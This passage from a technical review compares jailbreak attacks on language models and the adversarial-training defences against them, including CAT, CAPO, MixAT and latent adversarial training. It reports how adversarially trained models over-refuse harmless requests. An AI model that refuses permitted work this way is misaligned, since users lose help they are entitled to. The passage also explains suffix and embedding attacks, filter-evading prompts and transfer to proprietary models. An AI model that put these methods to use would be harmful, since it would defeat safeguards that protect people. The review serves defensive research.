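| Phi-4-mini | JailbreakBench | 65% ($\mathcal{I}$-GCG) | 75% |
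| GLM-4-9B | JailbreakBench | 77% ($\mathcal{I}$-GCG) | 88% |

The embedding attack did better on seven of these eight models, usually by 10 to 17 points, which is a much smaller gap than 100% against 34.5%. The table omits Dubey and colleagues' results for SmolLM3 and Mistral, which refuse almost nothing over twenty attempts. On Mistral, the text attack did better, by 95% to 70%.

Li and colleagues repeated their comparison on HarmBench and got the same ordering of GCG and the embedding attack on every model. But in that test BEAST, a text attack that builds its suffix by beam search, reached 44% on Vicuna, compared with 33% for the embedding attack. BEAST reached only 8% on Llama-2.

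$\mathcal{I}$-GCG was still slow, taking about 730 seconds (12 minutes) per request on average and 29 minutes on Llama-3.1. It is a stronger baseline than the 2023 version of GCG, but it may not be the strongest current text attack, and rankings change with the model and the judge. A claim that a continuous attack "beats text" relies on an old baseline if it is based on a comparison with plain GCG.

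### The inclusion argument

There is a simple reason to expect continuous attacks to do better. Every text suffix is also a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who may choose any $k$ vectors can always choose the ones that belong to the best $k$-token text. Write $\mathcal{T}_k$ for the sequences of $k$ real token embeddings and $\mathcal{M}_k$ for the sequences of $k$ token mixtures, the weighted averages that Geisler and colleagues optimise. Each set contains the previous one, and a minimum over a larger set can't be higher:

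$$\min_{v \,\in\, \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} L(v) \;\le\; \min_{v \,\in\, \mathcal{M}_k} L(v) \;\le\; \min_{v \,\in\, \mathcal{T}_k} L(v).$$

If a text suffix of $k$ tokens gets the model to comply, then so does some sequence of $k$ vectors, namely the embeddings of those tokens. So if no sequence of $k$ vectors works, no $k$-token suffix does either. This makes the unbounded embedding attack attractive as a worst-case test, since in principle one attack covers every suffix of that length.

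The inequality applies to the best possible attack, but researchers only have the best one their optimiser found. The loss of a deep network has many local minima, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. Circuit breakers are an example. According to Schwinn and colleagues, the developers' own evaluation included attacks on the model's internal vectors, and even those had little success. Schwinn and colleagues then started the optimisation from a different point, ran it for longer and reached a 100% success rate. The models had been vulnerable all along, and the earlier attacks had failed because they were too weak.

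The optimiser may also have the wrong objective. It lowers the loss on an affirmative opening, which doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, and the extra freedom of vectors can widen the gap between the two. In Li and colleagues' AdvBench test, Llama-3.2 was the only model on which the judges rated GCG more successful than the embedding attack, yet the embedding attack avoided refusal phrases in 83% of replies, compared with 48% for GCG.

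The argument also has conditions that real comparisons often break. The suffixes must have the same length, but AutoDAN and the adaptive attack use long templates, which a few appended vectors may not be able to match. The perturbation must also be unbounded. If each vector has to stay closer to its original token than any other token is, the permitted set contains no other text of that length, so the continuous attacks no longer include all text attacks. Resistance to small perturbations therefore doesn't by itself imply resistance to text. The argument also doesn't cover residual-stream interventions, at least in their usual form, because a single steering vector added at one layer can't reproduce everything a twenty-token suffix does.

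A successful continuous attack also doesn't imply that a successful text exists. If the loss in the two-token language were $(v_1 + v_2 + v_3 - 1.5)^2$, vectors could still reach a loss of 0, but no text could get below 0.25, because the tokens always add up to a whole number. The gap between vectors and text is much larger in real models. Twenty tokens from a list of 128,000 carry about 340 bits, while twenty vectors of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers carry about 1.3 million, so most of what the vectors can express has no counterpart in a text of the same length. A model that fails under an embedding attack may therefore be safe against every twenty-token suffix, although text attacks succeed often enough that this would be an optimistic guess for the models tested so far.

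### Turning vectors back into text

If attackers could convert the vectors from an embedding attack into tokens, they could use the result against as many models as a text attack, with less compute spent on the search. Schwinn and colleagues rounded each vector to the nearest token at the end of the attack and found, as Zou and colleagues had, that the resulting text was not an effective attack.

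The toy language shows why. Gradient descent on the original loss, starting from (0, 0, 0), moves all three values equally and stops at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the loss is 0. Rounding returns each value to 0 and the loss to 1, although changing a single token to 1 would have solved the problem. The shifts lowered the loss together, but each was small enough for rounding to remove. The same thing happened in Li and colleagues' attack on existing embeddings, where rounding restored the original prompt every time.

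Rounding to the nearest token during the search, rather than afterward, doesn't help much. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues rounded after each small gradient step, but found that the linear approximation behind GCG converged faster.

Relaxation methods keep the optimisation continuous but push it towards points where rounding does little damage. Geisler and colleagues gradually concentrate each position's weight on a few tokens during the search. In the toy problem, this would push one value up to 1 and the other two back to 0, and the optimiser could correct the total along the way.

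Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, add a penalty that pulls every vector towards the average token embedding $\bar{e}$:

$$L(v) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|v_j - \bar{e}\|_2^2.$$

They then round each vector to the nearest token. They argue that this works because most token embeddings lie near the average, so vectors kept near the average will also be near real tokens. Their evidence is a plot in which the coordinates of the average are all close to zero. This doesn't show that individual token embeddings are close to the average, because 1 and −1 also average to zero. The method may work simply because it stops the vectors from drifting far away from all tokens.

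It did work better than plain rounding. Jacob Chacko and colleagues tested five attacks on 200 requests from four benchmarks. The table gives success rates at the stricter of their two score thresholds.

| Model | Embedding attack, rounded | Geisler and colleagues' method | GCG | AutoDAN | Regularized Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5% | 7% | 10% | 18% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14% | 18.5% | 21% | 41% | 48% |
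| Falcon 7B | 13% | 19% | 45.5% | 38% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5% | 38.5% | 45% | 55% | 60.5% |
| MPT 7B | 17% | 22.5% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

Geisler and colleagues' method beat plain rounding on every model but did not match GCG on any. Regularized Relaxation beat GCG on three models and tied with it on two, and its developers report that it was about a hundred times as fast. They ran all the competing attacks themselves, so the reported gaps may be too large. Some of the rounded attack's successes may also have nothing to do with the suffix, since models like Mistral often comply with the request alone.

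Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *CCJA*, avoid rounding altogether by moving the perturbation into a second model. They use a masked language model, which has learned to fill in missing words and can turn its own hidden vectors back into fluent text. The target model first writes a short prefix that encourages it to follow instructions. The masked model encodes this prefix as vectors $h$, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, and the masked model's output layer turns $h + \delta$ into probabilities for each word. A differentiable form of sampling passes the resulting tokens to the target, so the gradient can run all the way back to $\delta$. The loss has two parts,

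$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{jailbreak}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

and the second keeps the new prefix close to the original one. The target only ever receives text.

CCJA had the highest success rate of five attacks on four of seven models, in tests that used AdvBench requests and Llama Guard as the judge. On Llama 3 it scored 74%, compared with 70% for AutoDAN and 51% for GCG. On Llama 2, GCG scored 65% and CCJA 62%. Zhou and colleagues write that CCJA was always first or second, but in their results it was third on one version of Mistral.

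Schwinn and colleagues fitted a universal embedding attack to Llama 2 on half of HarmBench's standard behaviours, then asked the attacked model to write text jailbreaks for the other half. These jailbreaks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 43.6%. Without the embedding attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write any, so the ASR was 0%.

The difference between 43.6% and 0% is large but easy to over-read. The attacked model produced 200 jailbreaks for each behaviour. If a behaviour counts as broken when any of the 200 works, and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.3% per attempt would be enough to reach 43.6%. The 0% also reflects Llama 2's refusal to write jailbreaks, not the quality of its jailbreaks. A better comparison would use jailbreaks from a similar model that had never been trained to refuse. The embedding attack stops the model from refusing, and the model then writes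 jailbreaks as PAIR's attacking model does, but with less feedback. No step in the experiment translates the vectors into words.

### Transfer, visibility and access

An attack made of text can be tried on another model, and sometimes works there, while an embedding attack must first have its vectors turned into text. GCG suffixes computed on small open-weight models also worked on large proprietary ones, and *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix optimised on one model and a single request can still transfer. Zhou and colleagues report that adding their prefixes to existing black-box attacks raised success rates against commercial models.

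An input filter can also inspect a text attack. GCG suffixes tend to look like random strings, and Zhou and colleagues measured this with perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. GCG's prompts scored between 125 and 448 depending on the target model, and CCJA's between 27 and 86, so CCJA's prompts would be much harder to catch with a filter that rejects improbable text. The perplexity figures probably contain a copying error, since four of the five attacks have identical values for two different 13-billion-parameter models, but the gap is large on the other models too.

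Continuous attacks avoid this problem, but the harmful request usually still appears in plain words, and a filter such as Llama Guard could flag it without detecting the perturbation. Since an attacker who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out, the perturbation's invisibility would matter mainly in cases like Yuan and colleagues' poisoning attack, where other people run the software.

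Finding some text attacks takes as much access to a model as finding continuous ones. GCG and the relaxation methods also need gradients, so against a proprietary model they depend on transfer from another model, while PAIR needs only the target's replies. An attacker who has the weights has little reason to prefer a text attack unless they plan to use it against a different model.

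## Adversarial training with perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training on text attacks is slow because each training example needs a fresh attack, and finding a single GCG suffix can take minutes. An attack on the embeddings takes only a few gradient steps. Continuous adversarial training therefore trains the model on perturbed embeddings, in the hope that it will also resist text attacks.

### The min-max objective

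Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training for image classifiers as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner problem, the attack, is to find the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice, the developer runs PGD on a batch of examples, updates the weights on the perturbed versions, and attacks the next batch using the new weights.

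For a linear score, the inner problem has an exact solution. If a high score $w^\top x$ is correct, the worst perturbation with max norm at most $\epsilon$ lowers it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 4,096 weights of size 0.01 and a radius of 0.05, the drop is 2.048, as in the earlier example. Training can offset this drop by raising the score more than 2.048 above the threshold, or reduce it by shrinking the weights.

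Miyato and colleagues brought this kind of training to language by perturbing embeddings, and FreeLB and SMART later did the same. The main aim was better generalisation rather than resistance to attackers. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, SMART used the perturbations to make models such as BERT behave more smoothly in the embedding space.

Jailbreaks are usually targeted attacks, so they require a different inner problem, in which the attack has to make a particular harmful reply more likely. The outer loss has to specify both what the model should avoid and what it should write instead.

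### R2D2

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which Xhonneux and colleagues describe as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks. Each harmful example in R2D2 contains a request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$. GCG finds a suffix that makes $\hat{y}$ likely, and the model trains to write $y$ and avoid $\hat{y}$ when given $x$ with that suffix. The model also trains on ordinary conversations, because Mazeika and colleagues found that it otherwise learned to refuse everything.

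R2D2 runs five GCG steps per attack, compared with the hundreds that attackers normally use, but each step tests 512 candidate suffixes. One attack therefore takes $5 \times 513 = 2{,}565$ forward passes and five backward passes. Training attacks 32 requests in each of 2,000 updates, and Xhonneux and colleagues put the total for the run at 165.6 million passes.

### CAT

Xhonneux and colleagues kept the structure of R2D2's loss but replaced the suffix with a bounded perturbation of the request's embeddings. An earlier edition of their paper called the method C-AdvUL, and the published one calls it CAT. The inner attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

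$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{bounded}}} \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a reply, and $x + \delta$ stands for the perturbed embeddings of the request. Ten gradient steps approximate the maximum. The model then trains on

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}} + \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}}\Big] \; \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{utility}}.$$

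The toward term raises the probability that the model responds to an attack with a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that". The away term lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and the utility term trains the model on ordinary conversations without perturbation.

Suppose the model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful reply 50%. The toward and away terms are then 1.61 and −0.69, which add up to 0.92. If an update moves the probabilities to 60% and 5%, the terms become 0.51 and −3.00, and the sum falls to −2.49.

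The away term has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful reply's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by another 4.6, although the model was already very unlikely to write it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training and that the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cutoff for the toward and away terms, below which further improvement counts for almost nothing. (The formula in the main text has the inequality the other way round, but the appendix describes clamping low values, which is the only version that makes sense.)

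R2D2 uses $-\log(1-p)$ for the away term, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful reply. This term is almost flat once $p$ is small, changing by only 0.01 as $p$ falls from 1% to 0.01%. Xhonneux and colleagues couldn't find a model trained with this term that was both robust and reasonably useful.

### CAPO

CAT needs ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, and training on them may change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. CAPO, called C-AdvIPO in the earlier edition, does without them. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of the DPO method in Meta's recipe, and compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, $f_0$:

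$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}{f_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*)}{f_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The quantity $h$ measures how much more the model under attack favours refusal over the harmful reply than the original did without an attack. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. Suppose the original gave the refusal 20% and the harmful reply 10%, while the attacked model gives them 10% and 40%. Then

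$$h = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.69 - 1.39 = -2.08,$$

and the loss is $(-2.08 - 2)^2 \approx 16.6$. It reaches zero when the attacked model favours refusal by about 15 to 1, which is $e^2$ times the original 2 to 1.

Past that point the loss rises again, so training does not keep making the model more likely to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues say the loss keeps the model close to the original. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target and tends to make the model more robust but less useful. The frozen copy always receives the unperturbed request, because perturbing its input as well made training unstable.

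### Cost

Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2. They left the original weights fixed and trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights. The radius they used for Gemma and Phi-3-mini is uncertain. The main text gives 0.1 for both, as a fraction of the average embedding size, but the appendix lists 0.3 for both under CAT, and 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-mini under CAPO.

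Each embedding attack took 20 passes, about 128 times fewer than the 2,570 in each R2D2 attack. Over the whole training run, CAPO needed 553,000 passes, 299 times fewer than R2D2, which is the paper's headline figure. CAT needed 234,000, about 700 times fewer. Total passes fell by a larger factor than passes per attack because CAT and CAPO also attacked fewer examples.

The saving in time seems much smaller. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained CAT on Zephyr in 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s, or about 13 GPU-hours. They quote 16 hours on eight A100s for R2D2, or 128 GPU-hours, so CAT took about a tenth of the GPU time. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on a single A100, and one of their own at 3.2 seconds. At that speed, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU-hours, nearly seven times the figure quoted in *MixAT*.

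### Robustness

The trained models resisted most of the text attacks much better than the originals. The table shows two of them. Each ASR comes from 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation quality out of 10, and the next column shows how many of a set of simple harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | Version | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
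|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4% | 8.1 | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 67.3% | 7.4 | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.5 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 54.3% | 6.7 | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 50.7% | 5.8 | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 54.1% | 5.3 | 64% | 20% | 0% | 7.5% |

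CAT gave little or no protection against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. CAPO protected much better against it, but the Mistral version also refused about a third of the harmless requests, so part of its resistance may come from refusing too much.

For Zephyr, the paper gives conflicting results against PAIR. The ASR is 40% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT in the text, but 60% and 0% in the bar chart. The full results table in the appendix lists 60% for R2D2 and 10% for a model labelled CAPO, whose MMLU, ARC and MT-Bench scores match CAT's in the chart. The correct figures are probably 60% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT, since each appears in two of the three places.

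Either way, the paper reports that CAT resists PAIR better than R2D2 does, but Dékány and colleagues found the opposite when they tested the published versions of both models. In their tests, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. PAIR's results depend on the judge and on the language model that rewrites the prompts, so a comparison from a single paper is weak evidence.

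These gains required the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the same preference loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini. Training with even a one-step gradient attack lowered Gemma's rate by 62.5 points. A likely reason is that these models already refuse most plain harmful requests, so they learn little from training on them. The perturbation pushes the model to comply, and training teaches it to refuse anyway.

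Adversarial training protects only against perturbations of limited size. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit, the embedding attack drove the loss to zero on all the adversarially trained models they tested.

### Refusing harmless requests

MMLU scores barely changed in these experiments, but a model can keep its score and still become much less useful. Chat software puts each message inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Researchers usually test knowledge on MMLU and ARC without the template and test resistance to attacks with it. A model could therefore refuse nearly everything in a real chat and still do well on both kinds of test. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that this way of testing is unrealistic, because chat software uses the template whatever the user asks.

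R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly more than the ordinary Zephyr, but refused the request "Tell me a story". It would tell one when asked "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also complied with a harmful request reworded in the same polite way. HarmBench phrases its requests as commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

To measure this, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands, such as requests to explain photosynthesis or describe how to knit a scarf. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them, and CAT's version of Zephyr answered 97.5%. Adding the template to MMLU was a much less sensitive test. R2D2 refused only 308 of 5,700 questions and CAT's Zephyr refused 217, probably because exam questions don't look like commands.

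The researchers also tested harmful requests that they had reworded politely. CAT reduced the success rate of these requests from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr and from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral. On Gemma trained with CAPO, the rate rose from 5% to 10%, a difference of two requests. The researchers warn that their classifier missed some harmful answers in this test.

CAT's 97.5% on harmless commands overstates how often the model answers harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. Dékány and colleagues used XSTest, a set of 250 such requests designed to detect over-refusal. The original Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the version trained with CAT 50.8%, and the version trained with R2D2 33.6%.

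Over-refusal also increases with the strength of the training. Dékány and colleagues multiplied the adapter's contribution to the weights by a factor between 0 and 1.5. Larger factors made the models more robust, but above 1, over-refusal began to make them much less useful. For a robust model, a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of usefulness.

### Why training on vectors might protect against text

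It is surprising that this training helps against text attacks at all, because the perturbations are much too small to turn one token's embedding into another's. Two tokens with embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, which is about 14 times a perturbation radius of 0.1 and 28 times a radius of 0.05. Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, but the proportions are similar for two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other. A GCG suffix also adds new tokens, which perturbing the existing ones cannot do. So the model never trains on anything like a text attack, and its resistance to text attacks is extrapolated from training on small perturbations.

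Robustness to small perturbations could extend to larger ones if training made the model less sensitive to its input in general. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is positive, the score is 0.5 at the first token, and it changes by up to 10 for each unit the embedding moves. A perturbation of length 0.1 can then lower the score by 1, which is enough to stop the refusal. Training could prevent this by reducing the sensitivity to just under 5. Swapping the first token for the second could then lower the score by up to about 7.1 instead of 14.1, which is less dangerous but still not safe. But a deep network could also learn to refuse throughout the small ball without changing its behavior outside it, leaving the swap as dangerous as before.

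Dékány and colleagues trained CAT on four models and found that it protected them from some text attacks far more than others. Their results show the ASR before and after training:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | At least one of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 55% | 100% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70% | 90% → 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% → 5% | 82.5% → 72.5% | 100% → 92.5% |
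| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 65% | 100% → 82.5% |

The last column counts a request as broken if any of six attacks succeeded, or if the model complied with the plain request. Resistance extended well to GCG suffixes but only partly to PAIR, and on Llama 3 it did not extend to PAIR at all. The perturbed requests that CAT trains on are probably more similar to GCG prompts, because GCG leaves the harmful request intact while PAIR can place it in a new scenario.

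Xhonneux and colleagues trained several versions of Gemma with CAPO and compared the loss that an embedding attack reached on each with the loss that GCG reached. A higher loss means a more resistant model. The two losses were strongly correlated ($r = 0.99$, $p = 0.0075$), which the researchers offer as further evidence for transfer. They conclude that continuous attacks can be a reliable proxy for text attacks.

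These two numbers imply that only four models were involved. With four data points, the usual two-sided $p$-value for a correlation is exactly $1 - |r|$, so $r = 0.9925$ gives $p = 0.0075$. With five points it would be about 0.001, and with three about 0.08. The paper also compares versions of Gemma trained at four different radii in another plot, and these are probably the same models.

One of those four models seems to have been useless, since it scored about 0% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. It also had the highest GCG loss in the appendix, about 14.9, while the lowest was nearly zero. It isn't clear which radius produced this model, because the appendix attributes the result to the smallest but the main text's description of the trade-off implies the largest. A model that no longer answers anything would be hard to attack by any method, and a single extreme point can produce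 a correlation this strong. The correlation therefore adds little to the direct tests with text attacks.

### A theory from linear regression

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a mathematical explanation for the transfer. They study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains $N$ points $x_i$ with labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$, where $w$ is different in each prompt, followed by a point whose label the model has to predict. The model is a transformer that multiplies every point by an embedding matrix $W$ and then applies a single layer of linear attention.

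During training, the attacker moves each embedding $W x_i$ by up to $\epsilon$. During testing, the attacker instead moves the last $M$ points themselves by up to $\rho$, before the model embeds them. The theorem bounds the expected squared error $R$ of the trained model under this second attack:

$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\big(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

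The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches vectors along its main directions. Since the radius $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, training with a larger $\epsilon$ in the embedding space lowers the bound on errors caused by attacks in the input space.

The bound is also better for matrices that stretch all directions about equally. If $W$ has singular values 1 and 1, the ratio $\sum_i \sigma_i^4 / (\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4)$ is 2 without adversarial training and 1 with $\epsilon = 1$. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5, the ratio is 257 without adversarial training and 15.1 with $\epsilon = 1$. In the second case, a radius of 0.1 would lower the ratio only to 256.6, because $0.1^4$ is negligible next to $0.5^4$. The theory therefore predicts little benefit from small radii unless $W$ has a singular value near zero.

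The analogy with jailbreaks is loose. In the theorem, the attacker moves points continuously to make a regression inaccurate, while a text attacker swaps tokens to get a harmful reply. Fu and Wang argue that the embedding steps are alike, since a language model also multiplies a vector for each token by a matrix. That vector has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so a token swap moves it by $\sqrt{2}$, and $\rho$ could be that large. But the theorem assumes that the points follow a normal distribution, which such vectors don't. The theorem also concerns a simplified training loss that is an upper bound on the real one. Showing that training without perturbations is worse would require a lower bound on the error.

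The result can also be read less favourably, because for a fixed $W$ the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows, whatever the prompt contains. A model that always predicts zero is the regression equivalent of a language model that refuses every request. It is perfectly robust, since no attack can change its answer, and its error is a constant that the $O(1)$ term absorbs.

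Fu and Wang used the theory to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is their average and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests and six text attacks. To measure usefulness, another model compared the replies with those of an older OpenAI model and counted how often they were better.

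ER-CAT's results were mixed. On Llama 2, it lowered GCG's success rate from CAT's 23.6% to 15.6% with almost no loss of usefulness. On Vicuna, it raised the win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's success rate also rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7% with no consistent gain in robustness.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. The lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna became more useful and slightly less robust. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 made little systematic difference, which surprised Fu and Wang. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would show whether the singular values matter, but they don't report one.

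In their baseline runs, ordinary CAT lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 64.4% to 7.8%, much more than in the tests by Dékány and colleagues, but the win rate fell from 76.9% to 36.7%. On Mistral, the win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. CAT can apparently make a model resist rewritten requests if its developer accepts a large loss of usefulness.

### Rewritten requests and harder examples

If training around the plain request protects poorly against rewritten ones, a developer can train around the rewritten ones as well. Dékány and colleagues do this in MixAT. They first rewrite the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturb the embeddings of the result. With $\mathcal{R}(x)$ for the set of rewritten requests, the perturbation set is

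$$\big\{x' + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\big\}.$$

In the two-token picture, MixAT adds more small balls around points that an attacker might actually use. By default, half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones.

| Model | Version | At least one of seven tests | GCG | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 67.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
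| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 12.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5% | 7.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 92.5% | 5.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 15.0% | 5.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 82.5% | 12.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

MixAT was far more robust than CAT on every model. (The text gives 12.5% for Zephyr where the table of results has 15%, a difference of one request.) Most of the gain was against attacks that rewrite the request, which MixAT also trains on, and it was no better than CAT against GCG on three of the four models. Over-refusal was still heavy. The original models answered at least 98% of the XSTest requests, but all the MixAT versions except Zephyr's answered fewer than half.

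Combining rewriting and perturbation in the same example worked better than using them separately. On Zephyr, training on rewritten requests alone left 77.5% of requests open to at least one attack, and GCG still succeeded on 55%. Alternating between rewritten and perturbed requests reduced the share open to at least one attack to 22.5%, and perturbing the rewritten requests reduced it to 15%. The training attacks also had to be computed on the model as it changed. When Dékány and colleagues computed all of them in advance on the original Llama 3, the share of requests open to at least one attack rose from 25% to 52.5%.

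The training mixture can also include GCG suffixes. With suffixes in a tenth of the training examples, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 22.5% to 2.5%, and the share vulnerable to at least one attack fell to 15%. But training on one H200 GPU took nearly 13 hours instead of 1 hour 40 minutes, losing much of the speed that made continuous training attractive.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the attacks unchanged and give more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average adversarial loss with

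$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{\lambda r + (\lambda + \kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}.$$

Each example receives a weight proportional to $e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}$, where $L$ is the loss on that example under attack and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The parameter $r$ limits how far the weights may depart from equal. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the one with the higher loss gets 55% of the weight when $\lambda + \kappa = 10$, which is close to an ordinary average, and 88% when $\lambda + \kappa = 1$.

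WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the model vulnerable to attack. On Mistral, it lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of the simple harmless commands. On Zephyr, it lowered CAPO's average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless commands that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version of WARDEN lowered CAT's average on Llama 3 from 6.3% to zero, but the model refused 35% of the harmless commands.

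The averages cover plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues didn't test PAIR, the attack CAT had been weakest against, or XSTest, which had exposed over-refusal that the simple commands missed. Their own training runs also show that these methods can be unreliable. When they retrained Mistral with ordinary CAPO, it complied with 67.5% of plain harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 55%, compared with 20% in the original paper.

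## Training against residual-stream perturbations

MixAT adds rewritten requests to the training data because training on CAT's small perturbations protects poorly against them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead perturbs the residual stream, where requests with the same meaning may have similar vectors even if they share few words.

### Why perturb a hidden layer

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) make the case for LAT in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They argue that developers can't search all the inputs a model might receive, but the model gradually compresses those inputs into a smaller set of concepts. A failure that is hard to trigger with text may therefore be easier to trigger by changing the vectors that represent those concepts.

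Suppose a hidden layer stores the apparent harmfulness of a request as a single number, and the model refuses when that number is above 1. A plain harmful request scores 3. Framing it as fiction lowers the score by 2.1, and translating it into a rare language lowers it by 2.5, so both versions get past the refusal. The two prompts may share no tokens, and a small perturbation of the original embeddings resembles neither. In the hidden layer, however, subtracting 2.5 lowers the score at least as much as either rewrite does. If training raises the plain request's score to 4, so that the model still refuses after this subtraction, it will refuse both rewritten prompts too.

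In real models, refusal seems to depend on several directions. Text can't produce every possible hidden state, so latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model partly on states that never occur. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the perturbations may cover failures that developers have no examples of.

To write the objective, split the network at one layer. Let $f_\theta$ compute the residual stream up to that layer and $g_\theta$ everything after it. Untargeted LAT is the min-max problem from the image work with the perturbation moved inward:

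$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the proper reply. In targeted LAT, the attacker aims for a bad reply $\hat{y}_i$, and the model trains to give the proper one anyway:

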